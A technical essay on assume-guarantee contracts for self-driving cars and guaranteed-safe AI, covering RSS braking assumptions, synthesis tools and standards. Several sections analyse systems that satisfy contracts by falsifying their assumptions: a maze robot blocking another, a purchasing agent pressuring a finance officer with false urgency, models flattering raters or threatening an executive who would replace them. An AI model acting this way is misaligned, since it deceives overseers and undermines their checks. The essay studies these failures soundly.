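The algebra gives the same kind of answer as before: either both cars cross or neither does. But the one-step rule doesn't help this time, because neither car has broken its promise at any step. However long a car has waited, it could still cross later.

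The simplest fix is to make one of the promises unconditional. A sign giving priority to one end of the bridge does this, so only one car's promise still depends on the other's. A deadline can also help by fixing a time at which the promise fails, but that time must be set by a clock. If each car promises to cross within a minute of the other's crossing, both can still wait forever without breaking their promises.

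Theorists have made some progress with liveness in general. Yih-Kuen Tsay gives composition rules that allow liveness properties in the assumptions. It is difficult to find rules that exclude the bridge without also excluding valid arguments. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, an earlier paper by Namjoshi and Trefler, shows that several sound rules engineers had used to verify large systems cannot prove certain true statements, most of them about liveness.

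This matters for AI because some promises that sound like safety properties are technically liveness properties. For example, "the system will hand back control when asked" is a liveness property unless it includes a time limit.

### RSS as a contract

Hasuo sets two requirements for every RSS rule, which together have the form of an assume-guarantee contract. The *safety* requirement is that the proper response avoids a collision. Its proof may assume that other vehicles act responsibly, meaning they follow the five common-sense principles of RSS. The *responsibility* requirement is that the car itself follows those principles while carrying out the response.

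So *A* is that the other road users act responsibly, and *G* is that this car has no collision and acts responsibly too. *G* includes acting responsibly because the proofs for other cars assume it, though it does nothing directly for this car's own passengers.

For a car following another in a single lane, Hasuo's responsibility proof is very short. The principles about not hitting someone from behind and about avoiding crashes when possible follow from the safety theorem, and the other three don't apply. But the safety theorem assumes that the front car keeps to its braking limit. The rear car therefore behaves responsibly if the front car does, and on a busy road the front car is also following another car. A car that crashes into the one ahead also slows down far faster than 8 m/s², which breaks the assumption of the car behind it.

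This reasoning is sound for the reason Abadi and Lamport gave, even though it resembles the dangerous circle. "No collision" and "never brake harder than the limit" are both safety properties, and the gap between cars takes time to close. If every car follows the rules, there is no first collision to start the chain. The original RSS paper proves this by induction over time.

The step from one car's guarantee to another car's assumption is less secure. Hasuo calls the responsibility argument informal, because the five principles have no mathematical definition and each scenario needs its own translation of them. Two correct proofs can be incompatible if their translations differ. Suppose the rear car's rule assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car's rule permits 9 m/s² in an emergency. From 30 m/s, the front car then stops in 50 metres instead of 56.25. In the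 worst case, a rear car that kept exactly its safe distance needs 6.25 metres more than it has, so the cars collide even though both kept their contracts.

Nobody has proved a guarantee for human drivers, so nothing cancels the assumption about their behaviour. When some of the drivers are human, that assumption stays in the combined contract, however many of the other cars are certified.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide responsibility in a similar way. Traffic rules give each vehicle a free space along its route, and if every vehicle drives safely within its own space, the whole system is safe. RSS needs a separate rule for every scenario, but they avoid this by treating a journey as a sequence of three types of situation (open road, merging and crossing). A safe policy for each type gives safe driving throughout, provided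 that the changes from one situation to the next meet some easily checked conditions. Like RSS, the result assumes that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, and it leaves perception to a separate module.

### What guaranteed-safe AI gains

The most obvious benefit for guaranteed-safe AI is that safety can be proved in parts. Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to split the safety claim for a whole AI system into smaller claims about its components. Each claim can be much simpler than a full description of everything around the component. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, another paper by Abadi and Lamport, gives an example of two processes that each control one number. The first process works correctly only if the second keeps its own number unchanged whenever the first number is larger. The proof for the first process needs to assume only this about the second, however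 complicated the second may be.

Lamport later became sceptical and called a paper on the subject *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. His scepticism seems reasonable when one designer has access to the whole system and could verify it directly, since splitting the proof adds the work of finding the right assumptions. It is less persuasive when a system must deal with other people's software, which its designer may never see.

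Contracts also let developers replace a component without redoing the proof for the rest of the system, provided the new component refines the old one's contract. This could save a great deal of work, because AI developers update their models often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers need not verify the whole system again after updating a component if it demonstrably meets the same contracts and obligations at its interfaces. It adds that a probabilistic guarantee must come with its assumptions about the inputs.

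*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works for a simplified emergency braking system. The system measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median is too, even if the camera is wrong. Vin and colleagues proved this and used their simulations to test the remaining conditions. This gave them a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

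Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took significant time, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the proofs for a drone of similar complexity in a few minutes.

The guarantee weakens, however, as more contracts are combined. If one contract holds with probability at least *p* and another with probability at least *q*, the method guarantees only that both hold with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. For components that are each 99 per cent reliable, this bound is 98 per cent with two components, 90 per cent with ten and zero with a hundred. A large system therefore needs components that are individually far more reliable than the whole.

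None of this gives any evidence that *A* is true. Composition can remove an assumption that another component guarantees, but the rest remain assumptions about the outside world. ScenicProver lets users support a contract with simulated tests, formal proofs, and assumptions to which they assign a probability. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99 per cent of the time, reasoning that someone could test this separately. The software records which conclusions depend on that assumption, which is useful to a regulator. But although an engineer can check brakes on a test track, no comparable test exists for the future behaviour of strangers.

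### Components that have no specification

Proof by parts also requires a specification for each part, and many AI components have none. For example, nobody has written a satisfactory mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so we can't state formally what it means for a neural network to recognise one. Dalrymple and colleagues call verifying such systems "compositional verification without compositional specifications", and point to a proposal by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues (2022) to infer the missing contracts.

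The proposal starts from the system as a whole, where safety is often easier to define. A car's designers don't need to define "pedestrian" to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object. An algorithm works backwards from this requirement to the conditions the neural network's output must meet for the rest of the car to stay safe. These conditions can be far less strict than perfect recognition. For example, mistaking a distant pedestrian for a post may do no harm if the car would slow down in time for either. Testers can then concentrate on the inputs for which an error would matter.

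Contract algebra has an operation of the same kind, the *quotient*. Given a contract (*A*, *G*) for the whole system and a contract (*A*′, *G*′) for the part that already exists, the missing part must satisfy

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

Suppose the two-car system must produce behaviour a whatever happens, and only the rear car exists, with its contract ({a, b}, {a, c, d}). The formula gives the missing component the contract ({a, c, d}, {a, b}). That component must keep the front car's braking within the limit, which is the front driver's duty, and may assume that the rear car keeps its own contract.

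An inferred contract specifies what the system needs from a component, and somebody still has to show that the component provides it. Developers can test a neural network and retrain it if it falls short. If the component is a person, the same calculation gives the behaviour that would make the system safe, and a designer could easily write that down as the assumption. The assumption would then reflect the system's limitations more than anything known about people. For example, if the rear car had weaker brakes, the assumption would require the driver in front to brake more gently.

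## Can a system keep its contract by making its assumptions false?

A system can keep its contract by making its assumption *A* false if the contract requires only that the guarantee hold whenever *A* does. Every history in which *A* is false then satisfies the contract. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, a coach promises a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep that promise by injuring one of the team's own players in the last few minutes.

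Vacuous satisfaction becomes a practical problem only when the system can influence its environment and some process is searching for the easiest way to satisfy the contract. Synthesis programs, which build controllers automatically from specifications, run such a search. They accept any policy that makes the formula true, even one that defeats the designer's purpose. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly let the system force a breach of the assumptions.

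### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example small enough to follow move by move. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted language for writing assumptions and guarantees. In it, as *Spectra* (2019) explains, a designer can state what is true at the start, what is true at every step, and what happens infinitely often. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, write the central condition as

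(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where GF p means that p is true infinitely often. In words, if the environment keeps returning to each of its goals, the system must keep returning to each of its own. Engineers accept the restriction because it makes synthesis affordable. The work grows with the square of the number of states, whereas for the full logic the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

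The maze has two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between rows. Two robots move through the maze at most one cell at a time and cannot share a cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | goal of the controlled robot | passage | goal of the other robot |
| Lower row | start and goal of the other robot | passage | start and goal of the controlled robot |

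The designer wants the controlled robot to visit both of its corners infinitely often. No policy can ensure this if the other robot may park in the passage forever. The designer therefore assumes that the other robot keeps visiting its own two corners, which forces it to leave the passage repeatedly.

With that assumption, the controlled robot can do its job. It waits until the other robot has gone up, moves into the lower middle cell, and stays there until the other robot reaches the upper right corner. Then it goes up and across to the upper left. The return journey works the same way in reverse.

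When Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool, it produced a different strategy. If the other robot goes up straight away, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there. If the other robot does not move at first, the controlled robot parks in the passage. Either way, the other robot can no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption is false. The contract is therefore satisfied even though the controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner and both robots fail at their tasks.

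When slugs produces a controller that obstructs other robots, the obstruction is an unintended result of the standard algorithm. The algorithm works backwards from good positions and ranks the rest by their distance from them. It counts a position as good if the controlled robot can either reach its own goal from there or keep the other robot from reaching its goal. Both kinds of position can receive the same rank, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing to reach the goal rather than block the other robot.

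Majumdar and colleagues rule out the obstruction with an extra requirement, which they call *non-conflictingness*. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumption. If *M* is the set of histories that a component allows, and pre(*X*) is the set of all finite beginnings of histories in *X*, the requirement is

pre(M) = pre(M ∩ A)

For every beginning it allows, the system must also allow at least one continuation in which *A* holds. A robot parked forever in the lower left corner fails this test because the other robot can never get back in.

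Their algorithm adds one level of iteration to the standard one. A position in which the controlled robot is waiting for the other now counts as good only if some path still leads from it towards the controlled robot's goal. In theory, the amount of computation grows at the same rate as before, at least for algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once. The next table shows the measured results for some of their mazes.

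| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The new algorithm was about ten times slower, and its strategies were far larger, but most of the extra size comes from actually doing the task. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version in which the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one, so the controlled robot could not block it. The standard algorithm's strategy for the twenty-row maze then needed 3,926 states instead of 64.

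Non-conflictingness requires only that *some* way to comply remain open, and the environment may be unable to use it. Suppose the other robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go on to the upper right. The cooperative strategy can leave the controlled robot standing in the other robot's path just when it needs to recharge. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume a "maximally flexible" environment.

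An inspector also cannot tell from a record of events whether a system met the requirement, because two systems can produce the same history even if only one of them left the other robot free to comply. The inspector would have to know what each system *would* have done if the other robot had moved differently. For the same reason, designers cannot add non-conflictingness to a GR(1) contract as one more clause, and enforcing it took a new algorithm.

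### Other ways to close the gap

A designer could instead assume only things that the system cannot affect. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example of the opposite extreme, where the contract assumes that the system's own output signal will eventually be on. The system can satisfy any contract with that assumption by never turning the signal on.

Aminof and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the environment be able to fulfil the assumption whatever the system does. Their assumption is a set of environment strategies, and the system cannot change which strategy it faces. In the contract algebra, however, the assumption is a set of histories, and the system helps determine which history occurs. Designers can check the stricter condition by swapping the roles and testing whether the environment could realize the assumption against a hostile system. *How to Handle Assumptions in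 Synthesis* calls this condition rather strong. In the maze, the assumption fails it because the other robot cannot visit a corner that someone else occupies. The designer would have to give up the assumption, and without it the task is impossible.

A milder version makes the assumption depend on the system's own conduct, which works for the evasions that the designer thinks of. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, assumed that a loaded forklift driving forward would eventually find a station, unless it stopped or reversed. Without that exception, the forklift could pick up its cargo, set off and stop forever. This would make the assumption false, so the forklift would satisfy its contract without delivering anything.

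GR(1) tools commonly use a stricter reading of "if *A*, then *G*", known as *strict implication*. The system must keep its every-step rules for as long as the environment has kept its own, even if the environment is bound to fail later. Abadi and Lamport's one-step rule rests on the same idea. Suppose a device must answer each request at the next step, and its environment is assumed to keep making requests forever but never to repeat one before it gets an answer. On the ordinary reading, the device can satisfy the contract by ignoring the first request, because the environment must then break an assumption by either asking again or staying silent forever. Strict implication rules this out because the device breaks its guarantee first.

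If the device promises only to answer *eventually*, it can again keep its contract by making its assumptions false, because there is no particular moment at which a liveness promise is broken. The goals in the maze are also liveness properties, so slugs produced the blocking strategy even though the tool uses strict implication, as Conner and colleagues note.

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) treat the environment's ability to comply as a separate goal. In their example, an IT provider promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will eventually deliver a new one, or repair the old one and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears, but the provider can block the road itself. If it blocks the road forever and does nothing else, it still keeps its contract, because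 the assumption is then false. It could also block the road while continually delivering new computers, which would meet the guarantee in full. A system that always delivers *G* may therefore still be forcing others to violate the assumption.

Bloem and colleagues distinguish fifteen levels of cooperation and synthesize a controller that always aims for the highest level it can reach. Their method covers a much wider range of specifications than GR(1), but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential. For GR(1), *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize controllers that never prevent any assumption from being met.

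A tool can also detect the problem without fixing it. Conner and colleagues check robot specifications by replacing the guarantee with one that nothing can satisfy, then testing whether the system can still win. If it can, it must be winning by making the assumptions fail. Their software can then identify a smallest set of assumptions responsible. It reports this as a warning but still lets engineers build the controller.

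The last group of repairs changes what happens after an assumption fails. Phan-Minh's *Contract-based Design* (2021) describes a car park run by robot valets, whose contract assumes that each valet works at a certain speed. A flat tyre on one car delays its valet and makes the assumption false. Under an ordinary contract, all the other valets may then stop working. Phan-Minh and Murray, in *Contracts of Reactivity*, propose contracts that set a new guarantee when the assumptions change, so that one failure does not cancel every duty. This reduces what a system gains from a failed assumption, but it does not forbid the system from causing the failure. If the new guarantee is easier to keep than the original, a program that looks for the easiest way to meet its contract still has an incentive to make the assumption false.

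### When the environment is a person

The robot in the maze makes compliance physically impossible. An AI system that deals with people can also persuade, pay, overload or deceive them until they stop behaving as the contract assumes. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has been proven never to cause a large loss, provided that the finance officer rejects every order that lacks a second quotation. The agent tells the officer that a supplier's offer expires within the hour, and the officer approves the order without a second quotation. The assumption is now false, so the proof no longer rules out a large loss.

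It matters whether the agent sent the message *in order to* cause the breach, because the remedies differ. One test is whether the system would have acted the same way if it gained nothing from the breach. The robot in the maze would not have, since it parked in the corner only because this released it from its task. Designers can discourage a system from deliberately making its assumptions false by changing the scoring. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives a ranking that puts outcomes where both the assumption and the guarantee hold at the top, and outcomes where both fail, like the parked robot's, at the bottom.

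Rescoring does less to stop a system from falsifying its assumptions as a side effect. If the purchasing agent has learned that urgent messages get orders approved, it will send them whether or not they affect its contract. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar possibility in a flight stabilization system that adds small forces to the pilot's own. The system can keep the flight smooth only if the pilot's movements are well behaved, but those movements depend partly on the forces it applies. It could therefore cause the behaviour that its designers assumed would not occur.

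Language models have influenced the people who judge them in both ways, though not under formal contracts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed training on users' approval ratings, which had taught the model to please the people judging its answers. Later that year Anthropic published simulations in which models from several developers threatened a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, so the result is better evidence that models can deliberately pressure an overseer than of how often they would.

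### Influence that leaves people free to comply

Non-conflictingness gives little protection here because it requires only that the assumption hold in some possible continuation. A finance officer who has received a bribe or a misleading message can still reject the order, so such a continuation always exists. Any influence short of force meets this requirement, and so does sending a reviewer more requests than anyone could read with care.

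Strict implication doesn't help either, because it rules out only systems that break their own promises first, and the purchasing agent breaks none before the officer does. The designer could drop every assumption that the agent might affect. The agent could then still rely on the bank's software to refuse payments above a limit, but it could assume hardly anything about the officer's judgement.

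A natural replacement is to limit how much *more likely* the system makes a breach. Let β(π) be the probability of a breach under the policy π, and let π₀ be some neutral policy. The requirement would be

β(π) − β(π₀) ≤ δ

for some small δ. In principle this covers bribery, pressure and overload alike. It needs a neutral policy for comparison, however, and there is no obvious candidate. An agent that never contacts the officer would have no influence, but it would not buy anything either.

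The difference is also hard to measure. Suppose the officer wrongly approves 1 per cent of orders under the neutral policy and 1.1 per cent under the agent's, which amounts to a thousand extra breaches per million orders. Detecting this difference would take about 160,000 orders under each policy, by the usual standards of a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection.

Gradual influence is harder still. If δ limits the change in any one week to 0.1 percentage points, an agent can raise the officer's error rate from 1 per cent to 6.2 per cent in a year without ever exceeding that limit. A limit on the total change would prevent this, but only if somebody knows how the officer would have behaved after a year without the agent, since people's habits also change for other reasons.

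Even a perfect measurement would leave a question of judgement. If the agent truthfully reports that the only other supplier has gone bankrupt, the officer may well approve the order without a second quotation. The agent has then caused a breach by giving the officer relevant information, which is part of its job. It would be too strict to count this as preventing compliance, but a rule that excuses it has to define which kinds of influence are legitimate.

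The system's influence also affects the calculation that Dalrymple and colleagues offer for a world model that might be wrong, because it makes the chance of an error at each step, ε, depend on the policy. The policy that scores best against the model may therefore make the model less accurate.

Restrictions on the system's own actions are more promising. The contract can forbid the agent from offering anything of value to the people who check it, or limit how many messages it sends them in a day. It can also require the agent to obtain the second quotation itself. These duties belong in the guarantee and should hold whether or not the officer behaves as assumed. A verifier can check many of them from the agent's outputs, without a model of the officer's mind. But they cover only the kinds of influence that somebody thought to list, and a ban on misleading statements is much harder to check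 than a limit on messages. RSS takes the same approach to reckless cutting in, specifying how much room the car must leave rather than considering whether the manoeuvre frightened the driver behind.

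## Who sets the assumptions, and how often do they fail on real roads?

Even if a system leaves other agents free to behave as it assumes, someone has to decide what it assumes. Designers can calculate what the system needs from others, measure what others do, or adopt limits set by a regulator or standards body. The choice affects how often the assumption is false, and so how much the guarantee is worth.

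### Calculating what the system needs

When a specification is unrealizable, a program can search for assumptions that would make it realizable. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a *counter-strategy*, an environment strategy that defeats every policy. Their program looks for simple statements that are true of every run the counter-strategy allows. Negating any of these gives a candidate assumption, because an environment that satisfies it cannot use that counter-strategy. If the environment has another way to win, the program repeats the process.

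One of their examples resembles the device with the *request* and *cancel* signals. It has the same two rules, with *clear* in place of *cancel*, and a second output, *valid*. The device must keep *valid* off while *clear* is on, and it must send *grant* and *valid* together infinitely often. No device can do this if the environment leaves *request* and *clear* on forever. One candidate assumption the program finds is that *request* is off infinitely often. This rules out the first counter-strategy, but the environment can still defeat the device by switching *request* on and off while leaving *clear* on. The user can guide the search by naming the signals that seem to be causing the problem, and can choose among the candidates. The program may find no solution within the number of rounds the user allows.

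An assumption can make the specification realizable and still be a bad one. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, require three things of it:

- It must be *sufficient*. Wherever the two sides could meet the specification by cooperating, the system must have a policy that meets it against every environment that keeps the assumption.
- It must be *implementable*, the condition that Aminof and colleagues also set: the environment can keep it whatever the system does.
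- It must be *permissive*, meaning that every history that satisfies the specification also satisfies the assumption.

A permissive assumption leaves the other agent more room to pursue its own goal. In one of their examples, the system needs events to end up within two positions, v₁ and v₂, and the other agent wants to stay at v₁ forever. An older method produces the assumption that if the other agent is at v₁ infinitely often, it also moves on infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but the other agent would have to give up its own goal to satisfy it. The permissive alternative assumes only that the other agent eventually stops making one particular move, which is compatible with both goals.

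Anand and colleagues' algorithm takes time at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of positions. Chatterjee and colleagues had looked for assumptions that restrict the environment as little as possible, an NP-hard problem with no known efficient solution. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) proves that there can be infinitely many optimal assumptions, so even unlimited computing power would not settle the choice. These programs also use no data about the environment, so given the same specification, they would compute the same assumption whether or not a city's drivers keep to it.

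### Measuring what people do

It is hard to set a realistic braking limit from traffic recordings, because they mostly capture ordinary braking and contain almost no information about the emergencies the limit is for. *Highway traffic data* (2019) analyses highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and finds that only 0.9 per cent of vehicles braked at 1.5 m/s² or more. None came close to the hardest braking possible in the clear weather of the recordings. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) reports that in city traffic only 7.9 per cent of 1,219 slowdowns reached 2.5 m/s², and none began with a time to collision of two seconds or less.

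*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives limits from nearly three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. The recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The limit for each scenario is the highest value anyone reached. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s².

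If a designer puts that figure into the RSS formula and keeps the other values from the earlier example, the safe distance at the campus speed limit of 50 km/h is zero. This is partly because the formula compares only final positions, which is not enough when the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add a check for this case, which raises the safe distance to about 55 centimetres. But if the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 18.4 metres. A limit set at the observed maximum cannot be exceeded in the data it came from, however short the recording, so its record there is no evidence that it will hold elsewhere.

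Researchers who calibrate RSS more carefully still reach very different values. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses two versions of RSS calibrated on recordings of ordinary driving. One assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 4.585 m/s², and the other allows up to 8.086 m/s². If nothing else changes, the safe distance at 30 m/s is 28 metres with the first value and 70.5 metres with the second.

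Other researchers have tried to make the values less arbitrary:

- *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) chooses them by optimization, using both safe and dangerous situations, and evaluates the result on driving data from Los Angeles. This reduces the need for large collections of near-crashes.
- *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a program for predicting how traffic will move, infers the limits from vehicles' past trajectories so that they vary with the setting. This avoids some unnecessary caution, but a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard.
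- *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) relies on custom. It sets the rear car's own braking at 6 m/s² so that the safe distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 metres and the formula 48.

The best evidence that RSS helps in real traffic comes from Shanghai. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 6,146 recorded cases of one car following another on a freeway, including 223 near-crashes. They added RSS to two existing methods of controlling a car's speed and compared the results with the human drivers' behaviour. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe. It was also too cautious in normal traffic, so they changed the formula to use the car's latest acceleration during the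 response time instead of the greatest possible one. With this change, the cars drove faster and closer together. The study is good evidence that RSS keeps more room than human drivers do in near-crashes, but it doesn't show how often drivers exceed an assumed limit.

### Why designers cannot simply assume the worst

Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, explain why a designer with unreliable measurements can't simply choose limits so extreme that nobody could exceed them. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners can fit better brakes and stickier tyres, so even that limit isn't certain. The self-driving car may also brake worse than expected because its brakes are hot or wet, its tyres are worn, or the road is slippery.

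A downhill slope makes this worse because the car presses less firmly on the road, which reduces friction, and gravity pulls it forwards. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, so less is left for braking. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the one behind, slightly to the side, has its tyres on ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. The table gives some of their results, in metres.

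| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

The left-hand column describes a rear car on ice. At this speed, a lane would carry about 120 cars an hour if every car kept 727 metres from the next, and 2,000 if they kept 40.5 metres, which suits two cars with good brakes on a good surface. Even the largest distance might not be enough. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that slides down one side of an icy valley and up the other, then slides back and hits the car following far behind it.

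The same difficulty arises with people. A child could run out from behind any parked car, but a self-driving car that always assumed one was about to would cause permanent gridlock. Human drivers slow down when they see a sign of danger, such as a ball rolling into the road.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. One region might be a flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another a steep road with patches of ice. The car estimates which region it is in from the weather, maps and its own sensors, and switches limits when conditions change. Within a region, the car can allow for the worst case and still drive. The uncertainty is now whether the car has picked the correct region, which the proof does not cover. This still seems better than a single compromise value, because engineers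 can see where the uncertainty lies and the car can use the limits of a more cautious region when in doubt.

### What the standards prescribe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limits. The nearest thing to a common rulebook is the *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846-2022), published by the engineers' association IEEE. It sets out the minimum that developers must assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

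The overview lists seven scenarios. The car is behind another road user, beside one, or between two. It meets oncoming traffic, or a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. The last two are intersections, one with a clear view and one where something blocks it. For each scenario, the draft names the quantities that need a limit. When the car is following another vehicle, the only one is the braking of the vehicle in front:

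β(t) ≤ βₘₐₓ

where β(t) is how hard that vehicle is braking at time *t*. If there is also a vehicle behind, developers need limits on how hard it may accelerate, how gently it may brake and how slowly its driver may respond. For someone crossing the road, the quantities include walking speed, response time and how quickly the person can change direction.

The draft gives no number for βₘₐₓ or any of the others, and sets no pass mark for a car in a given scenario. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" helps only a little, because it doesn't say how rare an event must be before developers may ignore it. A companion review of thirty earlier documents shows how widely the assumed values can vary. One source gives 4.6 m/s as the top speed of a pedestrian crossing illegally at an intersection. Another figure in the review is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the fastest sprinter has ever run.

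IEEE has since added two documents. The first, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024, 2025), gives developers ways to decide which assumptions apply, find values for them, update them as a situation unfolds, and check the chosen values against different performance targets. The second, IEEE 2846a-2025, amends the original standard and has almost the same stated scope. IEEE warns that none of the three guarantees the safety of the whole system, and the standard and its amendment also leave out errors of perception and prediction. Intel also left the numbers open in its software library for RSS. Its *Parameter Discussion* describes the library's values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

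Some regulators have been more specific. The 2022 overview quotes a German rule that automated vehicles may assume the vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the running example, this raises the safe distance at 30 m/s from 69.9 to 81.1 metres. The overview also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that counts braking at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure concerns the automated car's own braking, so only the German rule sets an assumption about other vehicles.

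Koopman and colleagues' results give IEEE a good reason not to prescribe one number for all conditions. But without a common number, two manufacturers can follow the same standard and offer different guarantees. If one assumes that the vehicle in front brakes at up to 4.6 m/s² and the other assumes up to 10 m/s², both have "considered" its braking. A common number, even an imperfect one, would let buyers compare the two guarantees. It would also prevent one car's rules from permitting harder braking than another car's proof assumes.

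### How often drivers break the limits

Drivers seem to keep within the braking limit nearly all the time, and no vehicle in highD came close to it. This doesn't prove that breaches are extremely rare, since seeing none among *N* vehicles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*N* at 95 per cent confidence, or about one in 33,000 for 100,000 vehicles.

RSS relies on other assumptions that drivers break far more often. Two of them are that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it and that nobody cuts in recklessly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) checked similar rules automatically on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. German drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. In both countries, roughly one lane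 change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

These figures are not exact breach rates for RSS, because Esterle and colleagues used a different formula for the safe distance, with a response time of one second, and chose recordings of dense traffic, where people drive close together. They found many more violations than an earlier study and attribute the difference to including the response time. The share of drivers counted as violating the safe distance therefore depends heavily on how that distance is defined.

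In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) applied a simpler test to recordings from six American cities, checking whether each driver stayed three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Just over half did so strictly, and nearly 80 per cent kept at least three quarters of that distance on average. Three seconds at 30 m/s is 90 metres, which is more than RSS requires with the values used here, so many drivers who failed the test may still have satisfied RSS.

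### From breach rates to the chance of harm

Let *H* be the event that the system causes harm during some period, and let *A* now stand for the event that the assumption holds throughout it. Harm happens either when *A* holds or when it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and not A) + P(H and A) ≤ P(not A) + P(H | A)

The proof applies to the last term. Even if the proof is perfect, this term still includes faulty sensors and failed brakes in a self-driving car, but engineers can test for those. The first term, P(not *A*), is the chance that somebody breaks the assumption.

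Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death in a billion hours. To establish this from the inequality alone, a manufacturer would have to show by observation that breaches are even rarer. That would take the enormous amount of driving that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. If drivers follow too closely 8 per cent of the time, the inequality is useless for that assumption.

Most breaches do no harm, however. At 8 per cent, drivers would spend 80,000 of every million hours too close to the vehicle in front, while American driving causes about one death in a million hours. Even if following too closely caused every one of those deaths, it would kill only once in 80,000 hours. A sharper inequality takes this into account:

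P(H) ≤ P(not A) × P(H | not A) + P(H | A)

The new factor, P(*H* | not *A*), is the chance of harm once somebody has broken the assumption. The proof doesn't give its value, but designers can reduce it by preparing the system for breaches.

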